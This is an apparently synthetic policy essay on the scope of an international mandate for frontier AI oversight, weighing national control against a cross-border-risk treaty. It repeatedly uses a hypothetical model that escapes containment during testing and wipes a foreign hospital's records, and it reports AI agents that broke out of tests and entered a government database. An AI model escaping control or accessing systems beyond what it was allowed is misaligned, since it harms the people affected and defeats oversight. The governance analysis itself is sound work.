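# How far an international body for frontier AI should reach: cross-border risk and domestic policy

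## What a mandate's scope is, and what counts as a spillover

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, but people almost everywhere use them or are affected by them. Governments and researchers are debating whether an international body should monitor these systems, and much of the disagreement is about how far its mandate should reach. The body could look only at dangers that cross borders. It could also examine the domestic rules that should contain those dangers, or go further and address harm that stays within one country.

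Suppose a company in one country trains a model, and during a test the model gets onto the open internet, breaks into computers in a second country and wipes a hospital's records, harming patients. (The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts a milder case, in which Australia's prime minister disclosed in September 2026 that an AI agent from the American company OpenAI had got into a government health statistics database.) May the second country demand the test logs, and if so, from the company or from the first country's government? May it ask why the regulator there let the test go ahead, or whether there is a regulator at all? Could an international body ask on its behalf, and could that body have asked a year earlier, before anything had gone wrong?

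The first country here is the source state, which has jurisdiction over the development or running of the system. The second is an affected state, meaning one where the effects fall on its territory or people. A case can have several of both, since a developer may train a model in one country, host it in another and sell it everywhere. A mandate is the legal text that sets out what an international body may do, on what subjects and towards whom, and its scope is the set of limits in that text. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) uses "surveillance" to mean regular review of states' policies by an international body, not spying.

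A spillover is an effect of one state's activities or policies on another state that the first has little reason to take into account. The patients in the hospital don't vote in the source state, so its government can easily spend too little on the inspections that would have protected them. The escaped model is a spillover, and so is a decision to drop safety rules to attract developers, if that pushes other countries to drop theirs. Transboundary harm is a narrower term for damage in one state from activities under the jurisdiction or control of another. It includes the damage from the escaped model but not the decline in safety standards, at least until lower standards lead to an accident. If drafters write "spillovers" when they mean "transboundary harm", they also allow the new body to discuss industrial policy.

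### Four choices of scope

Proposals for an AI body tend to start from an existing institution and adapt it. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review that covers forty-nine such proposals, sorts them by function into seven models, from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. Function leaves a great deal open. Two bodies could both carry out inspections, one of them at three laboratories for a single danger and the other at every firm that sells a chatbot. The difference between them is scope, and scope comes down to four choices:

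1. Which systems the body covers. Drafters often reach for a threshold, a stated level of computing power or capability above which a system falls under the mandate.
2. Which risks it deals with: one danger, every danger that crosses a border, or harm at home too.
3. What brings the mandate into play. This is the trigger, and it could be an incident, a capability level or simply a date in a review cycle.
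4. How far the body may look into domestic policy. At the shallow end it reads what governments choose to publish. Further in, it reviews their domestic safeguards, meaning their own laws, regulators and safety requirements for AI developers. Furthest in comes verification, where outsiders check that a state or a developer does what it has declared or promised.

Debates often confuse which risks a mandate covers with how far it reaches into domestic policy. A body limited to cross-border risks would still have to examine domestic policy, though people who favor that limit often assume otherwise. Suppose the mandate covers only one danger, a model that escapes its developer's control and attacks computers abroad. Whether a source state has that danger in hand depends on whether its law requires containment tests, whether its regulator employs anyone able to interpret the results, and whether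 developers must report near misses. To assess these domestic policies, the body would have to review most of the country's rules for frontier developers, yet it would have no mandate to address a hiring tool that discriminates against local applicants.

The choices also depend on one another. An incident trigger brings the body in after the hospital has lost its records. A capability trigger could bring it in earlier, but someone would first have to measure what the model can do, and that requires access to the developer before any incident has occurred.

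An international body must decide which AI systems to cover. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN's expert body for developing and codifying international law, faced the same difficulty when it wrote articles on hazardous activities. It considered annexing a list of activities but decided against it, because fast-moving technology would soon make the list outdated and because the risk of most activities depends on the particular application, the context and the manner of operation. A computing threshold for AI has both weaknesses, but it lets developers work out in advance whether a system is covered. *International AI Institutions* leaves the question of who may later change the threshold for further research.

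### What counts as a domestic matter

Any international body for frontier AI faces a sovereignty objection. Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the United Nations from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except through Security Council enforcement measures. Licensing a laboratory or setting safety standards for a company looks about as domestic as anything a government does.

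The leading authority on what "domestic" means comes from a nationality dispute that predates the UN Charter. In November 1921, decrees in the French protectorates of Tunis and Morocco gave French nationality to certain people born there who had a parent also born there. Britain objected on behalf of British subjects and took the dispute to the Council of the League of Nations. France invoked a clause of the League's Covenant that barred the Council from making recommendations on a matter that international law left solely to one state. With both governments' agreement, the Council asked the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, whether the clause applied.

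The Court ruled in February 1923 that the dispute was not solely a domestic matter. According to the University of Melbourne's summary, *Advisory Opinion No. 4 (Nationality Decrees issued in Tunis and Morocco)*, whether a matter is solely domestic is "an essentially relative question; it depends upon the development of international relations". Nationality was in principle for each state to settle. But Britain was relying on treaties that France said no longer applied, and resolving that disagreement required international law. The Court did not decide who was right about the decrees themselves.

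This cuts both ways for AI. An effect abroad is not enough to make a matter international, because the Court accepted that some matters closely concern other states and yet remain each state's own business, so long as international law does not regulate them. The hospital's government therefore cannot simply point to the damage. It needs a rule. On the other hand, states can make the rule whenever they like. A government that joins a treaty on AI safeguards has taken the subject out of its reserved domain towards the other parties, as far as the treaty goes. So Article 2(7) is a serious obstacle to a UN body that would act on a state without its consent, and a weak one to a body that states have agreed to. (The wording has changed since 1923. The Covenant had "solely" and referred to international law; the Charter has "essentially" and does not. A government could argue that the Charter protects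 more, though the point about treaty obligations seems to survive.)

### The duty to prevent harm across borders

International law already has a rule on cross-border harm that doesn't depend on an AI treaty, though how well it fits AI is uncertain. The rule began with the Trail Smelter case, in which fumes from a Canadian smelter drifted into the United States. In its 1941 award, the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, so as to cause injury by fumes in another state, provided that the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing. The International Court of Justice stated the rule more broadly in the Corfu Channel case of 1949: a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The Court set out these cases again in its July 2025 opinion on climate change, which the United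 Nations circulated as *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025).

Between those dates, the International Law Commission produced the most careful drafting. Its 2001 articles apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". The source state (the "State of origin") must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or at least minimise the risk. The articles do not cover harm that stays inside that state. Affected states have a right to take part in working out how to manage the risk, but they cannot veto the activity.

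"Significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be "serious" or "substantial". It must have a real detrimental effect, for instance on human health, industry or property, measurable by factual and objective standards. The Commission treats risk as a combination of probability and magnitude, so it includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster, which is close to what worries people about frontier AI. The Commission judges risk objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a developer's sincere belief that its model was harmless does not settle whether there was a risk.

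AI fits badly under the word "physical." The Commission included the word to keep the subject manageable, so that states could not use the articles to complain about each other's monetary or social policies. Under its commentary, the harm must come from the nature of the activity itself, with no policy decision in between. The articles therefore cover the risk that a weapons stockpile explodes, but not the possibility that its owner goes to war. A model that escapes during a test resembles the explosion. Using a released model to design a pathogen is arguably closer to the war, even though a pathogen is physical. It is also unclear whether a hospital's loss of records is a physical consequence at all.

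The articles are not a treaty either. Their special rapporteur, Pemmaraju (2023), recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly took note of them. The United Nations page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, lists no instrument that states had concluded based on the Commission's drafts.

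The duty requires a source state to exercise due diligence, which is an obligation of conduct: the state must use the means reasonably available to it, but it does not guarantee that nothing will go wrong. Under the 2025 opinion, a state must have legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement that cover both private and public operators, and it must keep watch so that the system works. It must also assess risks, keep up with the science and with international standards, and in some cases notify and consult the states that its activities may affect. It may not wait for full scientific certainty before acting. The standard rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm and with the state's capabilities, so if the duty applies to frontier AI at all, it is presumably strictest for the countries where the leading developers are.

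A state cannot use the weakness of its own law as a defense, a principle much older than the climate opinion. In the Alabama arbitration, over a warship built in Britain for the Confederacy, the British government defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns. The tribunal was unhappy with this definition because it overlooked a government's obligation to amend insufficient laws. After chemicals from the Sandoz company polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged to Germany that it had failed in due diligence by not adequately regulating its own pharmaceutical industry. The International Law Commission cites both cases in its commentary.

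How much of this carries over to AI is debatable. Some participants in the climate proceedings wanted to confine the duty to direct cross-border harm, but the Court found that it also applies where the damage comes from the combined acts of many states and companies. However, the opinion is advisory and concerns the environment. Corfu Channel, whose wording is not tied to pollution, is probably the more promising ground for an attack on a hospital's computers. But it concerns what a state knowingly allows, and a government may not know what happens in a private test. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports in *A landmark climate verdict* that the Court found that states owe their duties to protect the climate system to the international community as a whole. If a similar rule held for AI, a state could raise the matter without having suffered the damage, but it would still have nobody to send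 to investigate.

### What exists at the end of 2026

The nearest thing to a global body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created it in August 2025, together with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its forty members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. The Panel's main product is a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" annual summary report, and it may add thematic briefs.

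In terms of the four choices, the Panel has a broad scope but little power. It may write about the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in general, at home or abroad, with no threshold for the systems it considers. It works to a yearly calendar. But its task is to synthesise and analyse existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to obtain anything from a government or a company. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026, the Panel could describe the event and call it a warning, but it could not require the logs to be handed over.

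The one firm limit on subject matter is that the Panel and the Dialogue cover only non-military AI. In the United Nations draft of June 2025, the resolution only "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain. In the July 2025 draft, the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue are "limited to" that domain, and the final text kept the change. The UN General Assembly addresses military AI separately, in its *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*. The non-military limit is harder to apply than to write, since the same general-purpose model can serve a hospital and an army.

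The Global Dialogue is a meeting of up to two days a year where governments, companies, researchers and others discuss topics ranging from safe systems to open-source software and human rights. It takes place in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, and two co-chairs write a summary. After the second Dialogue's consultations, the co-chairs are to supply "common understandings" on priorities to the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement from which both bodies come. States may also reconsider the terms of reference at that review, in the Assembly's eighty-second session, and could widen the mandate then if they agree to do so.

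The national AI safety institutes also have a network. It links institutes that answer to their own governments, and it has no authority of its own over states or developers. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, written while the network was still emerging, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) identified it as one possible host for a yearly scientific report on advanced AI alone. This would be separate from a broader and slower UN report in which member states would be deeply involved, because breadth and inclusiveness reduce speed and technical depth. They also warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the content on risk and still lack the political legitimacy that states' involvement brings. The UN General Assembly later set up something quite close to that process, an annual report by independent scientists on a very broad subject.

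None of these arrangements has a mandate to review a state's safeguards or inspect a developer. An international institution with verification powers was still only a proposal in late November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The heads of government who called for one that September had asked UN members only to "explore" it. The General Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December, to build political support ahead of the Dialogue in May 2027.

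## The case for leaving frontier AI oversight to states

Many of the leading developers are based in the United States, whose government does not want an international body to oversee them. On 23 September 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". President Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that he prefers the term "superintelligence" to "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, Kratsios said that sovereign nations, responsible companies and free people, not a global regulator, would secure a prosperous future. He accepted international dialogue as long as it did not "drift towards global governance"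 (Anews, *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence*, 2026).

### The US position in 2026

The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records that Kratsios had said much the same to the Security Council a year before. He repeated it in New Delhi in February 2026, arguing that AI adoption cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control", according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. He therefore held this position before the summer's incidents and kept it afterwards.

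In June the State Department hosted the second summit of Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on critical and emerging technologies. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan as members. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, said at the summit that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not primarily through restriction. His stated goal was "innovation sovereignty", a country's ability to contribute to the next breakthroughs alongside trusted partners without having to build every layer of the technology at home. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau spoke more bluntly of "the myth of AI global governance", which he saw developing at the UN and in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a body that China promotes (Prokerala, *US rejects global AI governance*,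 2026).

Trump went furthest, telling leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," as Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported. In the same remarks, he said that AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be very careful in managing" them. So the official view is that frontier AI can be harmful and that national governments should manage it.

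The US government has begun to do some of that job at home. Kratsios told the Council that the government had worked with frontier laboratories on testing, set up clearinghouses for software vulnerabilities and clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses. A task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, first met in October. It has an initial term of 120 days and committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and enforcement. Boursorama's *Le groupe de travail américain sur l'IA trace la voie*, a translated Reuters report, describes planned protocols under which laboratories would warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards).

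The United States has also stayed in the network of national AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, its other members are eight countries and the EU. US officials evidently do not object to working with foreign experts on how to measure a model.

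### The refusal at the G7

The objection extended to a proposal from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026. At ministerial meetings in September and October, France asked the other members to commit to a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. The United States would not join a statement with the other six. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, told the French Senate that Washington wanted to follow its own approach and had asked the others to wait for the results of its assessment. *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (UA.News, 2026) relays her account from Politico Europe. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the plan was a vaguely defined framework and might create unnecessary bureaucracy.

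The complaint about vagueness has some merit. A group that "tests" models could compare results governments already hold or demand access to unreleased systems, which are very different commitments. But the group would have had seven members, all democracies and most of them military allies of the United States, so fear of Chinese inspectors or a UN secretariat doesn't explain the refusal.

The G7 produced a weaker agreement. On 20 October the ministers agreed to strengthen cooperation and to consider common methods of assessing risk, according to *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*, a Jiji Press report. The published document was France's own summary, which mentions the high-level group as something to consider. In a May declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the ministers had praised a framework under which companies report on how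 they manage AI risks. Washington may accept voluntary company reports but not joint government testing.

On 9 November President Macron gathered governments and companies behind a separate call for independent assessments and better incident reporting. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, so American developers have endorsed, in general terms, something close to what their government declined. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement has no timetable or sanctions. France planned to reopen the G7 talks in December, but it had little time because the presidency passes to the United States in 2027. The Russian press report *Рубио привёз на G7 повестку Трампа* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio arrived at November's foreign ministers' meeting promising an "innovation" agenda for superintelligence.

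### The arguments

**Accountability.** "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," Kratsios told the Council, and he advised other governments to do the same. If a safety rule closes a laboratory or delays a useful medicine, the people affected can vote out the government that made it, but they can't vote out an international secretariat. National rules can also reflect different national priorities. Japan's prime minister made this point after the Paris call, although her country supports closer cooperation on risk. But the accountability argument applies equally to foreigners exposed to the risk, who have no vote in the source state.

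A national government can quickly summon a company's executives and compel them by law. The United States suspended access to two Anthropic models in June within days of their launch, while two G7 meetings over two months did not produce even a working group. That comparison is a little unfair, since the G7 was slow because the US government said no, and the June order was fast partly because it was improvised. Anthropic said the negotiation to lift the order had no rules, protocol or playbook. A national government also holds information that it will not share with an international staff, such as which foreign services are trying to steal a model or which details of a weapon a test should check for. The American task force sits under the head of US intelligence for roughly this reason.

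**Model secrets.** To judge whether a developer can contain its model, an inspector needs test logs, a description of the safeguards and perhaps the model itself, all of which a thief would also want. A log that shows how a model got out of a test also partly shows how to repeat the escape. Each extra inspector could leak this material, and a body with wide membership can't easily turn away inspectors from a member state that others distrust. In September, *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA* (Saillofest, 2026) reported that the US government was refusing to let the two companies submit their newest models to independent evaluation, and that the government would have first access itself. The secrecy argument is strong against a demand for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system and allow anyone who has them to run it, but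 weak against a demand for a two-page incident report.

Trump describes AI as a race with China that one side will win. On that view, accepting inspection by an international body would slow its members down and leave everyone else free to catch up. Safety could suffer too, if the lead passes to developers who take less care. This is a good argument against a body with uneven membership, but not against a treaty that takes effect only when both the United States and China have joined, which drafters could easily specify. It is unclear whether China would accept inspectors in its own laboratories. The Center on International Cooperation observed that the two governments took opposite positions on new institutions at the Security Council, but it is much easier for a government to support an institution than to open a laboratory to inspectors. Trump's words, "any form", would also rule out a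 treaty that required both countries to join.

An international body's mandate can widen over time, which Kratsios calls "drift". Once a body has the staff and questionnaires to review a country's rules for one danger, it can add another subject with little extra work. Most member states would have no frontier laboratory, so wider rules would burden them little, and they might want the body to take up jobs, access or online content. The record varies by institution on whether existing mandates have widened and whether members agreed to it. A treaty can require every party's consent to an amendment, but that does less to restrain an official who reads the existing text broadly.

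### What would deal with risks that cross borders

Helberg said in June that Washington was carefully managing the release of its most advanced models so that "friends and partners around the world" would not get "attacked or compromised in unintended ways" (The National, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026). Under this arrangement, the source state protects others at its own discretion and decides who counts as a friend. Three alternatives are more definite, and some come from people who do not share the administration's view.

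#### A channel between the United States and China

On 21 September, Euronews' *Les États-Unis et la Chine veulent instaurer un "dialogue IA"* (2026) reported that the United States and China wanted to discuss shared concerns about AI. Four days later, after Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The Center on International Cooperation calls the arrangement "narrow", but the narrow scope is useful because it lets each government warn the other that a runaway system is not a deliberate attack without having to admit an inspector.

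An AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing gives only those two governments a voice. If an American model damages a hospital in China, Beijing can contact Washington directly. If the hospital is in Kenya or Brazil, its government has to persuade Washington or Beijing to raise the matter, and neither has much reason to use up goodwill on it. The channel is also used only after an incident, so it does little to prevent the first one.

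#### A standards body anchored in the United States

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed something with more reach. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organization that polices American brokers under government oversight. It would work like this:

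1. The body sets benchmarks and updates them regularly. Any model that passes certain scores is "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are public. Other models are exempt.
2. Developers at first volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The body tests them, with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception.
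3. Once the tests have proved themselves, a model must pass them before its developer may deploy it in the US market.
4. If the danger grows, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the frontier laboratories.

The plan addresses several of the arguments above. Classified knowledge stays with American agencies, and access to a large market gives foreign developers a reason to comply. The worry that the body's scope will grow remains, because the body would set and revise the benchmarks that define it.

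The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed it to varying degrees within a day, TechCentral reported. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. The administration has been less enthusiastic. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, said that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the American drug regulator.

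Affected states have no seat in this design. Hassabis would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board, but TechCentral points out that no African government would have a say in which models reach its market. Neither would France or Japan. Hassabis hopes the American start will lead to shared international standards, but the framework doesn't include a timetable or process for bringing in other governments, or a way to get a Chinese developer with no American customers to submit a model. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, says the voluntary stage yields "only a suggestion, not a standard".

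A test 30 days before release would also come too late to protect the hospital, because that model escaped while its developer was still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A body would have to inspect laboratories well before a release date to deal with such cases.

#### Domestic law that reaches foreign developers

A state can also regulate whoever sells to its people. The European Union's AI Act applies to developers outside the Union who place their models on its market. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) drew on a meeting of experts to set out how British law might do something similar. One mechanism is a "London Effect", in which a developer that has to meet strict rules in one market may find it cheaper to meet them everywhere. Another is a clause that covers any company whose systems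 could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. Such a clause would apply to the escaped model even if nobody had sold it in Britain. In other cases, Caputo and colleagues want regulators to rely on credible assurances from their foreign counterparts, so that Britain doesn't overreach. They add that no state can build such a system of mutual assurance alone. The British bill has been slow to appear, and a government update on AI in September 2026 did not list one.

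This route fits Kratsios's advice to other countries better than the other two do, and it gives more states a voice. But states with larger markets have more influence. A developer will change a model to keep its European customers, but may leave a small country that asks for the same change. People there might benefit from rules written in Brussels or London, but would have had no say in them.

The American position also contains a contradiction. New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* reports Helberg as saying that the United States will "resist the extraterritorial reach of censorship and burdensome regulations". Washington could reconcile the two statements by accepting foreign rules on what companies sell abroad and rejecting those on how they build and test models at home. But the developer's testing practices at home are what matter when a model escapes during a test.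 If the United States opposes both an international body and foreign laws that reach American laboratories, an affected state must rely on whatever safeguards Washington chooses.

### How much care a source state takes

The main objection to leaving oversight to states is the spillover problem. A source state bears the full burden of an extra safeguard but receives only part of the benefit, so it may take less care than other states need. (The next section illustrates this with numbers.) Accountability makes the problem worse, because the better a government represents its own people, the less reason it has to consider anyone else.

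Defenders of national oversight reply that American hospitals run much the same software as foreign ones, so a government that protects its own will also protect others. They add that American companies want foreign customers, whom careless releases would drive away. Both arguments are sound for some risks. An engineered pathogen would reach the source state too, so its government has a strong interest in preventing one even if it ignores deaths abroad. The arguments are weaker when the damage falls mostly elsewhere, for instance when a model attacks systems that only a few poorer countries still use.

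Incident records would help settle the dispute, especially if they showed how long the Australian government waited to hear about the OpenAI agent in its database, and whether an American agency would have waited as long. Under the task force's planned protocols, laboratories would warn "the government", meaning the American one. If the American government also passed those warnings on promptly to other states, allies and non-allies alike, the case for leaving oversight to states would be much stronger. If foreign governments regularly learned of such intrusions late or from the press, the reply would be stronger. What the tests cover is also evidence, because evaluators who check only for attacks on American infrastructure protect other countries' infrastructure only by luck.

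Existing inspectorates have handled industrial and military secrets for decades, and their record of leaks is a better guide than speculation to how often an international AI inspectorate would leak. The objection about rivals depends on whether China would accept inspection on equal terms, and nobody has yet made that offer.

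## The case for an international mandate limited to risks that cross borders

The standard rule in economics is that the lowest level of government that contains a problem's effects should deal with it. A town should handle its own street lighting. A river that floods two provinces concerns both, and a danger that reaches other countries needs an agreement between countries. People who favor a narrow AI mandate use this rule both to justify an international body and to set the limits of its work.

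### Why spillovers justify an international body

The American economist Mancur Olson set out the principle of "fiscal equivalence" in 1969, which holds that the people who benefit from a public service should be the people who pay for it. When some of the benefits go to people outside a jurisdiction, its taxpayers will fund too little of the service. Olson also described the opposite mismatch, in which a service benefits only one part of a large jurisdiction. Most taxpayers then get nothing from it and may vote it down even when it is worth its cost.

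In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), Wallace Oates made the argument for local control more precise. His decentralization theorem applies to a service that costs the same whichever level of government provides it and has no effects across borders. Local governments that each choose the amount that suits their own people will do at least as well as a central government that provides the same amount everywhere.

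The invented figures below show how the principle applies to AI safeguards. The units could be billions of dollars or anything else.

| Invented safeguard | Cost to source state | Saves source state | Saves other states | Net gain for everyone | Net gain for source state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment test | 10 | 6 | 30 | 26 | −4 |
| Pathogen screening | 10 | 12 | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| Audit of hiring tools | 10 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

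The containment test costs 10 and saves 36 across all states. But the source state would pay the full 10 and save only 6 itself, so it goes without the test.

Other states could pay for the test, and any sum between 4 and 30 would leave both sides better off. But if thirty states each save 1, each would prefer that the other twenty-nine pay. A government may also be reluctant to pay a richer country to stop endangering it.

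A bargain between source states looks more promising. Suppose two source states are each deciding whether to run the same test, and half of the 30 that each test saves abroad goes to the other. If both run it, each comes out 11 ahead (6 + 15 − 10). If only one runs it, that state is 4 behind and the one that cheats is 15 ahead. Each gains 4 by cheating whatever the other does, but if both cheat they are back at zero. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone won't solve it. Each state needs some way to check whether the other is running its test, so an argument based on harm abroad soon leads to verifying safeguards at home.

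The pathogen screening has an equally large spillover, yet the source state adopts it unprompted because the screening pays for itself at home. A big effect abroad is therefore not enough to show that a state needs outside pressure. What matters is whether counting the foreign benefit would change its decision. (It still might at the margin. If better screening cost another 10 and saved the source state only 3 more, it would stop at the basic version, however much the better one saved abroad.)

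With the hiring tools, everyone who would pay for the audit or benefit from it is in one country. If that country's government doesn't require the audit, either it has made a mistake or its voters see the matter differently, but no one abroad is harmed, so the spillover argument doesn't justify intervention by other states.

This argument leaves room for some kinds of outside review. Oates compared local choice with a single level imposed on everyone, and a body that only reads a country's rules and comments on them imposes nothing. The theorem also assumes that governments act for the people they govern. The argument applies to harms that are less than catastrophic, since a thousand wiped hospital databases are a spillover just as an engineered plague is. Drafters who confine a mandate to extreme risks therefore need a further reason, such as the effort of negotiating or the difficulty of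 getting rivals to agree on a long list.

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, took that cost seriously. They started from the premise that international cooperation is expensive and that many AI issues can do without it, and then compared nine policy areas on four factors that push states to cooperate:

- effects that cross borders
- regulatory arbitrage, where developers move to the state with the weakest rules
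- uneven capacity to govern
- interoperability, the practical benefit of having rules and methods that fit together

"What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?" finds strong benefits in international oversight of the companies that provide computing power, in model evaluations and in incident monitoring, and weaker or mixed benefits in data privacy and bias mitigation. A supporter of a narrow mandate would draw the line in roughly the same place. But only the first of the paper's four factors, harm that crosses borders, matches that supporter's argument. Another is states' uneven capacity to govern AI, since a state that cannot afford to test models may need help even when the harm would stay at home.

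### The ICT4Peace proposal

The ICT4Peace Foundation, based in Geneva, published the fullest recent version of the case for a narrow mandate in July 2026. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) divides AI governance into three layers and argues that governments have been wrong to try to coordinate on "AI" as a whole, because their national systems conflict at only a few points. He cites as precedent the shared standards for systemically important banks after 2008, which left the rest of banking regulation to each country.

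1. **A binding core.** A treaty would cover dangers that are both inherently transboundary and potentially catastrophic. Stauffacher lists two: people losing control of the most capable systems, and people using advanced AI to do biological, cyber or military damage. The list comes from a report that the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, launched in Geneva on 6 July with ICT4Peace, the international Red Cross federation and a security policy center.
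2. **Voluntary technical cooperation.** States and developers would share evaluation methods, formats for incident reports and standards for documenting models, and would recognize each other's assessments. The network of national AI institutes, the OECD and the UN's telecommunications agency would host the work.
3. **National discretion.** Each state would keep full control of deployment rules, online content, data policy, public procurement and industrial strategy.

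A system falls under the treaty's core if its training compute exceeded a threshold, to be set between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, and it has shown capability "well beyond the prior state of the art". A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would need about a month to reach the lower figure and ten months to reach the upper one. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk from 10²⁵ operations, so the treaty's threshold would be ten to a hundred times higher. Stauffacher accepts that a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide as developers learn to get more from each operation, and he wants the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to review it on a fixed schedule.

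He thinks this design could win over rivals because the rules depend on what a system can do, regardless of who built it. The same obligations would apply to American, Chinese and open models with equal abilities.

Most countries have no frontier developer, and Stauffacher doubts that they would sign a treaty that covers only risk. The UN's advisory body on AI found in 2024 that 118 countries were party to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance. Many of them could see a treaty on extreme risks as an attempt by the leading countries to keep others from catching up. Stauffacher therefore wants a bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which paired restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology. The AI version would offer help with adapting open models to local languages and needs, regional computing centers shared by several countries, and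 public funding for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. He warns that much of the Global South thinks the nuclear promise has not been fully kept, so access to AI would have to be funded and arrive early.

The bargain fits the spillover argument less well than he suggests. The countries that received technology under the nuclear treaty gave up weapons they might have built, whereas most of the countries receiving AI technology would give up frontier systems they have little prospect of building. They can offer their signatures, their markets and a refusal to host developers who want to escape the rules. The source states, meanwhile, would pay for both safeguards and access. In the two-state example, each source state comes out 11 ahead if both comply, so it could pay something and still benefit, but most of that gain comes from the other source state's restraint. The AI treaty would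 therefore depend on Washington and Beijing wanting it for their own protection.

The layers also separate some things that belong together. Loss of control is the first risk listed in the binding layer, but incident reporting is in the voluntary one, so the hospital whose records an escaped model wiped would have no right to the test logs. Deployment rules are entirely national, yet a developer's deployment decisions, such as whether to screen users or publish a model's weights, largely determine how easily someone can misuse the model to design a pathogen. Stauffacher defines the core's risks and its threshold but does not say what states must do about a system that crosses the threshold, or who would check.

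The threshold also has a drafting problem. Suppose one company builds a model far ahead of the rest and a competitor matches it six months later. The second model is just as dangerous, but on a literal reading the treaty would not cover it, because it is not well beyond the state of the art. A fixed level of capability, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network unaided, would avoid this. But duties that depend on capability can start too late, as in the hospital case, where the model escaped before anyone had finished establishing what it could do. Drafters could let the computing figure alone trigger duties to test and contain, and save the heavier duties for models that then prove dangerous.

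Finally, the UN bodies he assigns the work to would need new terms of reference, because their remit does not cover military misuse, which is part of his core. The Panel would also be a weak judge of demonstrated capability without a right to test results.

### How far similar proposals reach

The main ideas predate the incidents of 2026. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) starts from the same externality argument, that dangerous capabilities in one country's systems create risks for everyone. It describes four possible institutions, one each for building scientific consensus, setting standards, widening access and doing safety research. The standard-setter is the closest to a monitoring body. It would address global threats from advanced models, help states implement its standards and possibly monitor whether they comply.

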